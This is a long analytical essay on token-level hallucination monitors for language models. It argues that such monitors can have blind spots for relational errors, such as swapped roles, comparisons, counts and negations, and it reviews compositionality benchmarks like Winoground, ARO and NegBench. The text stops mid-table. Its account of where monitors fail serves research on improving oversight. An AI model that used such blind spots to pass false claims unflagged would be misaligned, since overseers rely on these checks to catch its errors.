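# Do Token-Level Output Monitors Miss Errors in Relations, Comparisons, Counts and Negations?

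## What token-level monitors score, and what makes a claim relational

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers usually call these false statements hallucinations, and they also use the word for statements that go beyond a source document the model was supposed to follow. Nobody can check all of this text by hand, so researchers build monitors, which are programs that read a model's output, or the numbers inside the model, and flag the parts that are probably wrong.

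A token-level monitor gives each token (a word or piece of a word) an error score and raises a flag when a score is high. This suits invented names, dates and citations, because each appears at a definite place in the text. Other errors can't be traced to a particular word. "Napoleon defeated Wellington at Waterloo" names two real generals and a real battle, but reverses who won. A relational error is a false claim like this about how real things connect, with no fabricated item in it. If token-level monitors systematically miss relational errors, a monitor could catch most hallucinations in a test and still miss nearly all the relational ones.

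### Tokens, hidden states and scores

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and the language model predicts one token after another. The model processes each token in its own column. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe each column as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each of which turns the token's vector (a list of numbers) into a new vector. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state.

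The columns exchange information through attention. In simplified form, attention computes the new vector at position i as a weighted sum of the vectors at positions 1 to i, with larger weights for the vectors most similar to the one at i. A hidden state therefore contains information about earlier tokens as well as its own. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector at "it" can contain information from "chicken" and "road". It can't contain information from "tired", because a model that generates text from left to right doesn't pass information from later tokens back to earlier ones.

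Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) define the monitor's task in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector takes a question and an answer and gives each answer token a score between 0 and 1. Neighbouring tokens that score above a threshold form a span. Detectors differ mostly in where the scores come from, and there are three main families.

The monitors that need the least compute use next-token uncertainty. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A monitor can use the negative log-likelihood of the token the model wrote, −log P, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. It can instead use the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spread its probability over many tokens. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in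 which the text so far is "The Bank of Canada is expected to" and the model assigns 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". The entropy is about 0.90 in natural logarithms. If a single word had probability 0.9, the entropy would be about 0.4.

A model can spread its probability over several tokens for harmless reasons. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found entropy near zero at most tokens, with a few sharp spikes. A spike can mean that probability is divided between different answers or between ways of writing the same answer. In one of their cases, the correct answer, Saint Basil's Cathedral, held about half of the probability, but this was split among "Saint", "St" and "C", so a competing token ranked first with 0.312.

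Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, show the same weakness on an error that involves no invented name. Football players swap positions, and the model has to keep track of who plays where. This record of which attribute or role belongs to which entity is known as binding. Alice, the right midfielder, trades places with Claire, but the model writes that Claire is now left midfielder. It gives the wrong word "left" a probability of 0.773, and gives 0.252 to the harmless "At" that opens the closing sentence, where "After" or "Now" would also have worked. The negative log-likelihoods are 0.26 for "left" and 1.38 for "At", so a monitor that uses them ranks "At" as much more suspect than "left". This is a single case that Wen and colleagues picked to motivate a different score, which does single out "left" and is based on how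 much a token's probability moves when small noise disturbs the preceding tokens.

Another kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads a hidden state. In the simplest version, the score is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and w and b are weights learned from labelled examples. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with uncertainty scores on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents and people marked for unsupported passages. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random error above a random correct item, so 0.5 is guessing. Negative log-likelihood, an uncertainty score, had an AUC of about 0.47, and a plain hidden-state probe had about 0.88.

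That gap probably overstates the probe's advantage a little, because a second, open model supplied both the probabilities and the hidden states. The likelihoods therefore did not measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer. Furumai and colleagues also built their own detector, which runs the open model over each answer with and without the documents and classifies the change in every token's hidden state. It reached about 0.93.

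The last group of monitors is separate taggers, which need no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer. For *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a text encoder on RAGTruth to read the source documents, the question and the answer together. The encoder gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported, and neighbouring tokens above 0.5 are joined into one span. Min and colleagues trained a tagger that needs no source text. It reads a mathematics problem and a worked solution, and marks the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong.

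### From token scores to a flag

In this example, the output "Lise Meitner was born in Vienna in 1868" and its scores are invented. The city is right, but Meitner was born in 1878.

| Lise | Meit | ner | was | born | in | Vienna | in | 18 | 68 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

The monitor can turn these eleven scores into a decision with the span-max rule, which gives each span the highest score of any token in it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to entities, meaning named or countable items such as people, places, dates and citations. Here "Lise Meitner" gets 0.05, "Vienna" gets 0.11 and "1868" gets 0.83, so with a threshold of 0.5 the monitor flags only the year. If it averaged over the whole sentence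 instead, the score would be 0.13 and it would flag nothing. Taking the maximum makes sense because the error is often in one token, as it is here, where "68" makes the date wrong although "18" is correct.

But someone has to choose which spans the monitor uses. If the output is changed to "Lise Meitner died in Vienna in 1878", the person, city and year do belong together, and the wrong word is "died", which is not in an entity span. A monitor that uses only the scores on entities leaves out the score at "died", however high it is. It can still catch the error if "Vienna" or "1878" scores higher after "died" than after "born", but whether that happens is an empirical question.

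Furumai and colleagues avoid discarding scores by giving a whole answer the highest score of any of its tokens. This makes long answers more likely to be flagged by mistake, because they have more tokens that could score high by chance. On whole answers, their detector beat the best rival when it used hidden states from one open model and did slightly worse than the best rival when it used another's. They suggest that judging a whole answer may require global signals that no single token score provides.

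### Claims as relations

To say precisely what is wrong with "died", it helps to write the claim in pieces. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, a benchmark of planted errors in four languages, use the form

p = ⟨r; e₁, …, eₖ; a⟩

where r is the relation, e₁ to eₖ are its arguments, and a holds optional attributes such as dates, quantities and polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negative). Meitner's birth comes out as ⟨born in; Lise Meitner, Vienna; year = 1878⟩. No software parses sentences into this form. It is a way of defining error types, and Abdaljalil and colleagues produce the actual errors by controlled edits that people then check.

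They call an error entity-level when the relation and attributes match the reference but at least one argument differs. An error is relation-level when the arguments match but the relation or an attribute differs, and sentence-level when the reference has no corresponding claim.

A compositional claim is one whose truth depends on how its parts combine. The notation makes it easy to list five ways such a claim can be false even when every name in it is real.

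| Kind of error | True | False | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation or swapped roles | Aristotle taught Alexander the Great. | Alexander the Great taught Aristotle. | the order of the arguments |
| Comparison | The Nile is longer than the Danube. | The Nile is shorter than the Danube. | r: longer → shorter |
| Count | Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes. | a: quantity 2 → 3 |
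| Negation | Alfred Hitchcock never won the Academy Award for Best Director. | Alfred Hitchcock won the Academy Award for Best Director. | a: polarity |
| Order of events | The Berlin Wall fell before the Soviet Union dissolved. | The Berlin Wall fell after the Soviet Union dissolved. | r: before → after |

Each row is a minimal pair, two texts that differ by one small edit that changes whether the claim is true. If the top row had a wrong relation but unchanged roles, it would read "Aristotle fathered Alexander the Great."

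These errors differ a good deal in what a token-level monitor can flag. The false count contains a wrong word, "three". The false sentence about Hitchcock is missing the word "never", so a monitor has to flag a correct word nearby, such as "won". The comparison depends on two river lengths that the sentence doesn't give.

Whether an error counts as entity-level or relational also depends partly on labelling convention. The definitions in *Halluverse-M3* make swapped roles entity-level errors, because each slot holds a different name, even though the sentence contains exactly the right names. They make a wrong birth year a relation-level error, because an attribute has changed, while Obeso and colleagues count dates as entities. A detector that is good at catching wrong years could therefore score well on "relation errors" in one benchmark and on "entity errors" in another. In *Mycelium*,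 a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) found such mismatches across many error typologies. For studying what monitors miss, it seems more useful to count swapped roles as relational errors and a lone wrong date as an entity error.

### Three things "token-level" can mean

Belikova and Rykov distinguish the unit at which people annotate errors, the unit at which a detector predicts them, and the unit at which a metric scores the result. For relational errors, we also need to distinguish these units from the information available to the detector. "Token-level" can describe where a detector assigns scores, what its training labels mark, or what it can read.

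Every monitor described above assigns one score to each token, but this is a matter of output format and settles very little about whether the monitor misses relational errors.

The labels matter more. Obeso's probes learn from labels on entities, whereas RAGTruth's annotators could mark any unsupported stretch of text. Kovács and Recski reproduce a case in which the source says the third quartile splits off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data, but the answer says "highest 75%". The annotator marked those two words as the error, even though they don't name an entity and each appears in the source. A tagger trained on RAGTruth therefore learns from at least some examples where the error is in how words are combined.

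Labels can also be much coarser. For the HalluRAG benchmark, GPT-4o judged whole sentences, so Furumai and colleagues had to mark every token as hallucinated in a sentence judged to contain a hallucination. Such choices affect scores. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric paired with each.

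Monitors differ just as widely in what information they use to score a token. A word list with a fixed score for every token would use only the token itself, so it would give "Napoleon defeated Wellington" and "Wellington defeated Napoleon" the same scores in a different order. All the monitors above also use context. A token's probability depends on everything before it, although an uncertainty monitor reduces all of that to one number. A probe uses a whole vector, which attention has built from the question and the answer so far. LettuceDetect's encoder reads text in both directions, so its score for "Napoleon" can depend on "Wellington" two words later. A probe that runs while a left-to-right model writes can't use later words, so the earliest place it could register the error in "Napoleon defeated Wellington" is "Wellington".

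A score on one token can therefore depend on a whole sentence. Anyone who argues that a monitor must miss relations because it scores tokens has to show either that the scorer lacks the relevant information or that training never tied that information to the score. More context would help with missing information, but if the training labels are the problem, they need to be changed.

### Averages and blind spots

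AUC summarizes a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but a monitor in use has one threshold. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate better describes that situation. It is the share of errors the monitor catches when its threshold lets it wrongly flag a set share of correct items, often 10%. When errors are rare, AUC can also be high even if many of the flagged tokens are correct. In the comparison by Furumai and colleagues, the plain probe had an AUC of 0.89 with one open model but an average precision of only 0.39. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged tokens that are errors, averaged over thresholds.

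A monitor's coverage is the share of all errors it catches in a stated setting, at a stated false-positive rate. A blind spot is a class of errors that the monitor flags hardly more often than it flags correct text. A monitor can have both high coverage and a blind spot.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 errors, of which 900 are fabricated entities and 100 are relational. A hypothetical detector has an AUC of 0.95 on the fabricated entities and 0.52 on the relational errors. At a 10% false-positive rate, it catches 85% and 11% of them, respectively. If both types are scored against the same correct items, the overall AUC is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.52, or about 0.91. The detector catches 765 + 11 = 776 errors, a coverage of about 78%. Both overall figures look respectable even though the detector barely beats chance on relational errors, which make up 10% of all errors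 but 40% of those it misses (89 of 224).

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that overall accuracy, recall or AUC can hide performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The weak subsets tended to be rare, poorly labelled or hard to tell apart from the rest, and relational errors could plausibly be all three. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about language models and recommends scoring each subset of the test set separately.

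The overall figure also depends on the mix of errors. If half of the 1,000 errors were relational, the same detector at the same threshold would have an AUC of about 0.74 and a coverage of 48%.

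## Can a score on single tokens register an error in a relation?

Explaining why a real monitor would barely beat chance on relational errors is harder than inventing a detector that does. One very simple kind of monitor provably must, and the proof also shows what a better monitor needs.

### Scores that ignore context

Suppose Ana hired Ben, and a language model writes "Ben hired Ana". Take a monitor that works like the word list mentioned earlier, with a fixed score s(v) for every token v. To score a sentence x₁, …, xₙ, it pools the token scores by taking their maximum or their mean:

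max(s(x₁), …, s(xₙ)) or (s(x₁) + … + s(xₙ)) / n

Reordering a list of numbers changes neither its largest member nor its sum. If "Ana" scores 0.2, "hired" 0.1 and "Ben" 0.3, the true sentence and the false one both have a maximum of 0.3 and a mean of 0.2. This holds whatever the scores are, so more training data can't help. (Some tokenizers encode a name at the very start of a text differently from the same name after a space, but putting "Yesterday" in front of both sentences takes care of that.)

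If a test set pairs every true sentence with a false one made by reversing it, the true and false sentences have exactly the same scores. The monitor's AUC is then 0.5, and at a 10% false-positive rate it catches 10% of the errors, which is no better than chance. The same is true for comparisons ("The Danube is longer than the Nile"), the order of events ("The Soviet Union dissolved before the Berlin Wall fell") and counts swapped between two people, because all of these errors rearrange the tokens of a true sentence.

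Combining the scores in a more elaborate way makes no difference as long as the method ignores order. *Deep Sets* (2017) proves that, for items from a countable set such as a vocabulary, a function ignores order if and only if it has the form ρ(Σ φ(xᵢ)). *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) restates this theorem. Even if φ turned each token into a thousand numbers and ρ were a large neural network, the two sentences about Ana and Ben would still get the same score.

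The proof applies only to monitors that score each token without context and pool the scores without regard to order, and only to errors that rearrange the same tokens. Deleting "never" from the sentence about Hitchcock changes the tokens, so even a context-free monitor can score the two versions differently. But it must give "never" the same score in every sentence, although the word makes some sentences true and others false.

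### What changes with hidden states

A token's hidden state depends on its context. "Ana hired Ben." and "Ben hired Ana." end in the same token, the full stop, but its hidden states in the two sentences almost certainly differ. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token.

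Nikolaou and colleagues start from the fact that hidden states are real-analytic functions of the model's weights, a strong form of smoothness. Two given texts therefore have the same state either at every weight setting or only on a set of settings with measure zero, meaning it has no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the texts different states. Random initialization then avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and they show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights onto it. The exceptions are artificial, such as two tokens sharing exactly the same input vector, or come from rounding. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two texts with the same state.

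So the word-order proof fails for probes. The score σ(w·h + b) at the full stop will differ between the two sentences for nearly any choice of w, but the difference may not show which one is false. A linear probe works only if false claims in general shift the hidden state in roughly the same direction, and a state can identify a sentence without making its truth easy to read. Similarly, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the states determine a single correct text, but that computing it is difficult. The model must also have learned who hired whom, because even a perfect record of the word order doesn't contain that fact.

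There is evidence that late tokens carry information about whether the whole claim is true, at least for simple statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the model on the same prompt with "Chicago" replaced by "Toronto", which makes the statement true. They copied hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

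Copying the state at the city name had a large effect, as expected. So did copying the states at the statement's last word and its full stop, where the tokens are identical in both runs. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that these states store whether the statement is true. States at the full stop also separated true from false statements when the researchers left out the labelled examples and the question, so this separation did not depend on the prompt asking for a verdict, which might have led the model to compute one.

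Longer texts give weaker support. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to find the sentences where a model's reasoning goes wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the hidden states of all tokens so far gave an AUC of about 0.82. Averaging only those of the current sentence, with the last token weighted about 2.7 times as heavily as the first, gave about 0.88. Because the second method changes both the span and the weighting, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the late tokens. In *DRIFT* (2026), a detector's AUC rose steadily as it read more of each answer, but it was only 0.049 higher on the full text than on the first 5% of the tokens. Most of what that detector used was evidently available early in the answer, and it may have been something like the difficulty of the question.

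If the signal that a claim is false appears at the full stop, a monitor that reads only entity spans misses it. Training can make this worse. Obeso and colleagues label every token outside a marked span 0, including the full stop after a false claim, so their probes learn to give low scores at the position where Marks and Tegmark found the clearest sign of falsehood. The effect is probably mild, since tokens inside spans count ten times as much in the training loss.

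### No single token is wrong

When Lise Meitner's birth year is wrong, the error is in one token, "68". If Ana hired Ben, the false sentence "Ben hired Ana" has no such token. "Ben" is wrong if the rest of the sentence is about who hired Ana, "Ana" if it is about whom Ben hired, and "hired" if it is about what Ben did to Ana. An editor could swap the names or change the verb to "was hired by", and these corrections change different words. Obeso and colleagues concede the same point about their own method, writing that in a relational error "there is no single hallucinated entity to detect".

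Even when the error is a single number, it can be unclear which tokens are wrong. In *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for scoring claims in four languages, one answer contains the wrong price "$1,699", which the tokenizer splits into "$", "1", "," and "699". The dollar sign and the comma could also appear in the correct price, so whether to mark them is an arbitrary choice. Dentan and colleagues label claims instead of tokens for this reason.

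A monitor trained on token labels can miss an error when annotators choose arbitrarily which word to mark. Suppose three annotators agree that "Ben hired Ana" is false, but one marks "Ben", another "hired" and the third "Ana". Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when each word's score equals the share of annotators who marked it, so a perfectly trained detector gives each word 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags nothing, even under the span-max rule. Real annotators do disagree about where errors begin and end.

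Labelling the whole clause removes this problem. Obeso and colleagues' annotation model sometimes does this when it can't attribute an error to one entity, as with "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". But a long label is awkward for a streaming monitor, which scores each token as the monitored model writes it. After writing "Ben", the model could still go on to write that Ben joined Ana's firm, so a positive label on "Ben" requires the probe to predict an error that the model hasn't made yet.

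A streaming monitor also can't take back a score. If the text continues "Ben hired Ana, according to a rumour that proved false", a high score at "Ana" was reasonable when the monitor gave it but is wrong by the end of the sentence. *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2023) studies this problem for systems that label text as it arrives. Systems that only add labels have stable outputs but never recover from a mistake. One alternative is to process the whole text again after every token, which for a transformer takes on the order of 1² + 2² + … + n² operations. For 100 tokens, that is about 34 times as many operations as a single pass over the finished text.

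A streaming monitor can still catch a relational error late. It can give "Ben" 0.05 and the full stop 0.9, which makes little difference to a reader who sees only that the sentence was flagged. But the high score doesn't show where the error occurred, and it comes too late to stop the model from completing the false claim. Lu and colleagues give each sentence of reasoning two scores, one for whether the sentence introduces an error and one for whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. The second score can fall again if the model corrects itself, so the monitor can update its assessment without changing earlier scores.

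Another option is to score the connections between words. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, parse a sentence into dependency arcs, the grammatical links between a word and the words that depend on it. For each link, their detector combines the vectors of both words with the type of link to predict whether a source text supports that link. In "Ben hired Ana", it would score the link that makes Ben the subject of "hired" and the link that makes Ana its object. Both links are wrong, so the error doesn't have to be assigned to a single word.

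Goyal and Durrett created training data by swapping words within sentences and labelling every new link between words as wrong. A detector trained on this data classified 98.5% of links correctly in other swapped sentences, but only 71.6% in text from a paraphrasing model. Training on the paraphrasing model's own outputs raised accuracy on such text to 88.4%, with 90.2% on the swapped sentences. Artificial swaps seem to be a poor substitute for the errors models make. The method also can't judge a link that the output leaves out, so it can't flag a missing "never".

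### Negation as a product

Negation causes a different problem, which can be derived with simple algebra. Let a be +1 if a sentence pairs things that belong together, such as Paris and France, and −1 if it doesn't. Let p, the polarity, be +1 if the sentence affirms the pairing and −1 if it denies it. If truth is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, it equals a × p.

| Sentence | Association a | Polarity p | Truth a × p |
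|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe on these two features computes w₁a + w₂p + b and calls a sentence true if the result is positive. To get both true sentences right it needs

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0,

and adding these gives b > 0. To get both false sentences right it needs

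w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0,

and adding these gives b < 0. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so the best such a probe can do is three sentences out of four.

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences does worse than chance on negated ones. In its training data p is always +1 and a always equals the sentence's truth value, so a positive weight on a gives perfect results. In negated sentences a is always the opposite of the truth value, so the probe ranks every false sentence as more believable than every true one. Its AUC as an error detector is therefore 0, and the monitor flags correct denials and lets false ones through.

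If the hidden state also contains the product m = a × p, a linear probe can get every case right by putting all its weight on m. The model must have computed this product, which is possible because transformer layers are not linear. A slightly more powerful probe could also compute the product itself, for instance as max(0, a + p) + max(0, −a − p) − 1.

There is some evidence that a feature like a is realistic. Marks and Tegmark suggested that models might represent "close association" separately from truth, and next-token probabilities largely fit that idea. For statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. When "not" was added to the same statements, the correlation was −0.63. For statements about Spanish words and their English meanings, the correlation was 0.95 without "not" and −0.89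 with it. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gave France the highest probability of any country.

Comparisons have the same structure. Let a be +1 if the first number is larger and −1 if it is not, and let p be +1 for "larger than" and −1 for "smaller than". Marks and Tegmark found that in the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B, true statements were separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", but in a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. That would make sense if the smaller model represented mostly a and the larger one represented something closer to the product of a and p. They also found that probes generalized better when trained on statements together with their opposites.

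### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

Next-token probability depends on word order, but it is still a poor sign of relational error. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that every token in a false claim can be likely given the tokens before it. After "Ben hired", a model may assign "Ana" a high probability because the two names are associated, even if Ana hired Ben.

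A low probability is also hard to interpret. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty at a given word: uncertainty about which type of claim to make next (such as when someone graduated or in what subject), about how to word it, and about the fact itself. Only the last matters for catching errors, and the other two add noise.

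Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to remove the noise. It takes the model's ten most likely choices for a word, including the one it wrote, and puts each in turn at the end of the claim so far. A separate classifier then decides whether the new version entails what the model wrote, contradicts it or is neutral. The score for the word xⱼ is

CCP(xⱼ) = Σ P(choices that entail) / Σ P(choices that entail or contradict),

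and the uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of the CCPs of its words.

In an example with invented numbers, a model has written "Ana is a" and assigns the next word a probability of 0.40 for "doctor", 0.20 for "physician", 0.15 for "lawyer" and 0.25 for "mother". It writes "doctor". "Physician" means the same, "lawyer" contradicts it, and "mother" is excluded because it begins a different sort of claim. The CCP is (0.40 + 0.20) / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 0.80, twice the plain probability. If the other words in the claim add no uncertainty, the claim's uncertainty is 0.20, compared with 0.60 from the plain probability.

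On biographies by four English-language models, CCP had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.71, while plain probability had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.64. On 100 claims that people checked, CCP reached 0.78 and the best simpler score reached 0.69. So separating doubt about facts from doubt about wording helps. Fadeeva and colleagues' main results cover all false claims together, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain, if any, comes from catching relational errors.

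One detail of the implementation may make CCP less sensitive to errors in relations. Fadeeva and colleagues set CCP to 1 for all function words, using a standard list from the programming library NLTK that includes "not", "before", "after" and "by". Suppose a model has written "The Berlin Wall fell" and gives a probability of 0.55 to "after" and 0.45 to "before". The formula alone would give 0.55, showing that the model was nearly guessing, but the implementation gives 1, which indicates no doubt. Leaving out function words was sensible for the test on biographies, where it raised the AUC by 0.03, but it also removes many of the words that express negation, order and role.

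The classifier also compares texts only up to the word being scored, so it must classify "Ben joined" against "Ben hired" without the words that show whom the sentence is about. No version of CCP can detect an error when the model gives the wrong word such a high probability that there are no likely alternatives to compare.

Later tests have been less favourable to CCP and to uncertainty scores in general. *IUQ* (2026) measured AUCs of about 0.62 to 0.68 for CCP on long answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores, including CCP, on four datasets and found that their link to hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

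Some of CCP's inventors have since moved to trained detectors. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trains a small transformer that takes as input the language model's attention weights and token probabilities, along with a marker for which tokens belong to the claim. It processes the tokens together and gives the whole claim one score. On biographies, the area under its precision–recall curve was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for CCP and 0.29 for guessing. The detector doesn't have to identify which token is wrong, because its only training label is whether the claim is supported.

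### What the theory settles

The impossibility result applies only to monitors that score each token without its context and ignore order when combining the scores, so it doesn't apply to any of the probes, uncertainty scores or taggers described so far.

The arguments about blame, negation and wording lead to testable predictions for monitors that use context. A probe trained on affirmative sentences should rank negated ones backwards, unless the model has already combined association with polarity. A monitor that reads only entity spans should catch more relational errors once it also reads the full stop, provided its training didn't suppress the score there. Uncertainty scores should catch only the relational errors that the model was uncertain about. The theory doesn't predict the size of these effects, and a large enough model with suitable labels might show none of them.

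## Compositionality benchmarks for vision-language and text models

Much of the suspicion that AI models lose track of relations comes from tests with images. In a compositionality benchmark, a model must pick which of two texts fits an image or another text. The two texts differ in meaning but share nearly all their words, so checking which words appear helps little.

Early models did very badly on these tests. Many of them worked like OpenAI's CLIP, which turns a caption and an image into one vector each (an embedding) and scores the match by the inner product of the two vectors. A token-level monitor works differently, so CLIP's failures are at best indirect evidence about monitors. Newer models do much better, and some of the tests turned out to be flawed.

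### Scoring one Winoground item

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model being tested scores all four combinations of caption and image.

| Caption | Image of plants around a bulb | Image of a bulb around plants |
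|---|---|---|
| some plants surrounding a lightbulb | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| a lightbulb surrounding some plants | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The text score is 1 if the right caption scores higher than the wrong one for both images. Here it is 1, because 0.30 is higher than 0.28 and 0.36 is higher than 0.34. The image score is 1 if the right image scores higher than the wrong one for both captions. Here it is 0, because the first caption scores 0.34 with the wrong image and 0.30 with the right one. The group score is 1 only if both other scores are 1, so it is also 0.

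A model that guesses gets text and image scores of 25% each, since each score requires getting two 50/50 choices right. An example counts toward the group score only if the two correct combinations have the two highest scores of the four. Six different pairs could be the top two, all equally likely, so the group score from guessing is 1/6, or 16.7%.

Crowd workers had a group score of 85.5%. All the models tested in 2022 scored below chance, with CLIP at 8% and the best model at 14.5%. A model can score below chance by preferring one image regardless of the caption, as in the invented example. CLIP's text score was about 31%, slightly above chance.

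Some items are difficult for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. But those items are too few to explain a score of 8%.

CLIP-style models have barely improved since. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores of 10.75% for SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-style model, and 13.25% for its giant version. GPT-4.1, which generates text and can take images as input, scored 69.75% when Zhu, Zhang and Tang tested it in *Test-Time Matching* (2025).

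Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what models can do. They count an item as correct if the right pairing has the higher total. In the example above, the right pairing totals 0.66 and the wrong one 0.62, so the item now counts as correct. This scoring raised GPT-4.1 to 91.4% and an older SigLIP model from about 10% to 67%. Chance accuracy also rises, from 16.7% to 50%, but 67% is still clearly above it, so even a CLIP-style vector seems to keep some information about word order.

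A monitor couldn't use this more generous scoring, which relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. A monitor reads a single answer, without a correct version to compare it with, and checks its score against a fixed threshold. AUC over all the items is closer to that situation because it compares scores across different items. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC on Winoground of 0.91 for GPT-5-mini, but only 0.73 to 0.78 for three open models.

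### Why CLIP could ignore word order

Winoground is small, and its items vary a lot. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. Its relation test has about 24,000 cases in which the model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute test has about 29,000 cases in which the wrong caption swaps two properties, as in "the open cat and the crouched door". In the order test, the model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions.

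Chance accuracy is 50% on the relation and attribute tests and 20% on the order test. CLIP scored 62% on attributes, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verb relations. BLIP, another model of the period, scored 88% on attributes but only 56% on verb relations, and it gave a probability of 81% to the caption in which the grass eats the horse. On the order test, BLIP scored close to chance and a third model, Flava, scored below chance.

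Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace this to contrastive training, in which the model gets a batch of images and captions and learns to score the matching pairs above all the others. The other captions in a batch are usually unrelated, so "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right picture, and the model gains little from learning which one eats the other. To test this, they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard retrieval datasets. Most models lost only a little accuracy at finding the right image, so those datasets couldn't have revealed the problem.

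Current generative models do much better on ARO. In tests by Saito and colleagues, GPT-5-mini had an AUC of 0.92, and the three open models had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.85. These AUCs are hard to compare with the old accuracies, and ARO has a more serious problem, discussed below.

### Negation

CLIP's errors on negation are more systematic. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, which includes multiple-choice questions with four captions per image. A caption can affirm an object ("This image includes A"), deny one ("This image does not include B"), or do both. Random guessing would score 25%, and the highest score among the five small CLIP models compared was 39%, on the COCO photo collection.

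The average obscures a large gap between affirmative and negative captions. On another photo collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. It often chose a caption that said a clearly visible object was absent, presumably because the object's name matched the picture. A scorer that used the association *a* from the derivation above and ignored the polarity *p* would behave this way.

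Compressing a whole caption into one vector does not seem to explain CLIP's trouble with negation. Alhamoud and colleagues also examined a text-only sentence encoder, which compresses text in the same way, and its vectors clearly separated "X" from "not X", while CLIP's overlapped. They suspect the cause is the training data, in which captions rarely describe what a picture lacks. Further training on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised CLIP's score from 39% to 54%. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) reached 79.5% on the same kind of question with a correction that needs no retraining. Without a correction, larger models were no better than small ones at rejecting images that contain an excluded object.

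Generative models again score much higher, though newer versions aren't always better. *Explicit Logic Channel for Validation and Enhancement of MLLMs on Zero-Shot Tasks* (2026) reports these accuracies on NegBench's COCO questions:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 49% |
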